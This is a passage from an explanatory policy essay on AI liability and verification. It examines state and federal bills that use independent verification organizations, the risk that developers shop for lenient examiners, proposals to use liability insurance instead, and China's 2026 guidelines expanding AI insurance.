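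The legal reward is small. A company can present its verification in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, but only if the harm is one that the verifier checked for. The act does not specify how much weight the court should give it. The verification would help the hardware shop's supplier if the chatbot's advice injured someone, but probably not if a client sued over lost money. A company loses this benefit if it was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a correction that the verifier required. The verification does not help a company against the state's attorney general.

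Connecticut may also judge the pilot too early. The pilot runs until March 2031, but the department has to evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Before that evaluation, the department must approve verifiers and the verifiers must test some models. Few lawsuits in which a verification mattered are likely to have finished by then.

Ohio's House Bill 628, from December 2025, would offer much more. If an IVO had verified a system against a particular risk, courts would presume that the company was not liable for that kind of harm. The victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had deliberately acted wrongly, misled the verifier, or concealed a serious risk it discovered later.

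This could remove liability insurers' reason to improve safety. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives advice on industrial chemicals, a $150,000 chemist prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year. If the presumption let victims win only one case in ten, the chemist would save the company or its insurer only $30,000, so the company would hire one only if the verifier insisted. Victims would then depend almost entirely on whether the verifier had thought of the right precaution.

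A similar California bill, SB 813, would also have protected certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has only ordered a study of the IVO model.

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the licensing. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, would give the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce and narrow the duty to hire an IVO. CSIS describes the draft's threshold for that duty as $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the new bill covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

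Those developers would need a report from their IVO at least every six months. The IVO would send it to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The bill would override state laws that give developers new duties on risk reports, audits and incidents, which probably includes much of what Illinois and New York require. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

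Even if Congress passed the bill, its checks would not cover how ordinary businesses use AI. The hardware shop's insurer might learn that a developer guards its models well against theft, but not how often the shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Would developers choose the easiest examiner?

Developers would usually choose and pay the independent verification organization (IVO) that checks them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that developers would look for a lenient one, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before 2008. An IVO that wanted repeat business would learn to be lenient. Competition among IVOs, which supporters count on to improve testing, could make testing worse, because developers with more IVOs to choose from would more easily find a lenient one.

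Supporters answer that government would supervise the IVOs. CSIS says the Connecticut and Ohio schemes both bar an IVO's staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they check. However, Connecticut's section only requires applicants to have policies on independence and conflicts of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom emphasises that the bill holds developers and IVOs to the same public standard.

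Banning an IVO from owning shares does not remove the pressure to be lenient with developers that pay it fees. The threat of losing its licence can outweigh that pressure if the government is likely enough to notice leniency. Suppose an IVO earns $3 million a year from a developer and has a 50 percent chance of losing that customer if it is strict. Strictness then costs it an expected $1.5 million. If its licence is worth $30 million and only a disaster, with a 1 percent chance a year, would expose its leniency, being lenient costs it an expected $300,000. But if officials who read its reports had more than a 5 percent chance of catching it each year, the IVO would do better to be strict.

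Weil answers that a government able to second-guess the IVOs would hardly need them, but this goes a little too far. Tax authorities check a small share of returns without having the staff to prepare everyone's accounts, and an agency could likewise repeat a few of an IVO's tests each year. It would still need some people who understood frontier models and could resist pressure from very rich companies. It would be simpler for the agency to assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a levy on the industry, so that developers couldn't reward leniency with repeat business.

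Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and have the insurers verify them. An insurer that passed a dangerous developer would have to pay the claims. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which it already knows how to do. Weil thinks Congress could add this to the FRONTIER Act by amendment.

Developers could shop for a lenient insurer too. Cyber insurers had their own money at stake and still kept their checks light to win customers. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and wants insurers to hold enough capital and leave developers with part of each loss. He also accepts that in the worst disasters insurers would have little more at stake than a paid auditor, because they could not cover the losses. For those disasters he would add public oversight and let courts award punitive damages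 after a near miss, so that developers pay for the risk they took even if no disaster follows.

This weakens his case for insurers over the IVOs in the federal bill, which deal only with catastrophes. A $1 billion loss might just be insurable if Congress required the cover, but a $100 billion loss is not. His argument is much stronger for everyday harm by deployers, where insurers can pay and the losses would matter to them. CSIS answers that insurers could use IVOs' reports and still have their money at risk. That would work as long as the insurer, not the company it covers, decided which IVOs to trust.

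### Insurance as industrial policy in China

China's government has told its insurers to expand cover for AI. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. The guidelines list AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion among the priority sectors, and call for a national system of reserves to support specialised policies, with first trials around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern region that includes Hong Kong. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for generative AI that infringes copyright, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation.

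CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where insurers are withdrawing and the federal government has no position on whether they should. It reports that Chinese technology insurance premiums grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the industry overall. But that growth came before the guidelines and covers all technology insurance, not just AI. CSIS doesn't say how many Chinese companies have AI cover or have adopted AI because of it. American companies have been adopting AI faster since the exclusions began.

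Chinese companies may also have less need for liability cover. CSIS notes that insurers there face fewer lawsuits, so going uninsured is less risky for a Chinese company than for an American one. If the United States copied the guidelines, it would be asking insurers to cover far more expensive claims.

The policy is meant to speed up adoption, which does not necessarily make AI safer. If a state reserve helps pay claims, a Chinese insurer has less reason to find out whether a customer tests its chatbot. It could still offer a discount to customers that do, and PICC may be large enough to insist on precautions that a smaller insurer could not. But an insurer will find it awkward to turn away careless customers when its government wants more companies to use AI.
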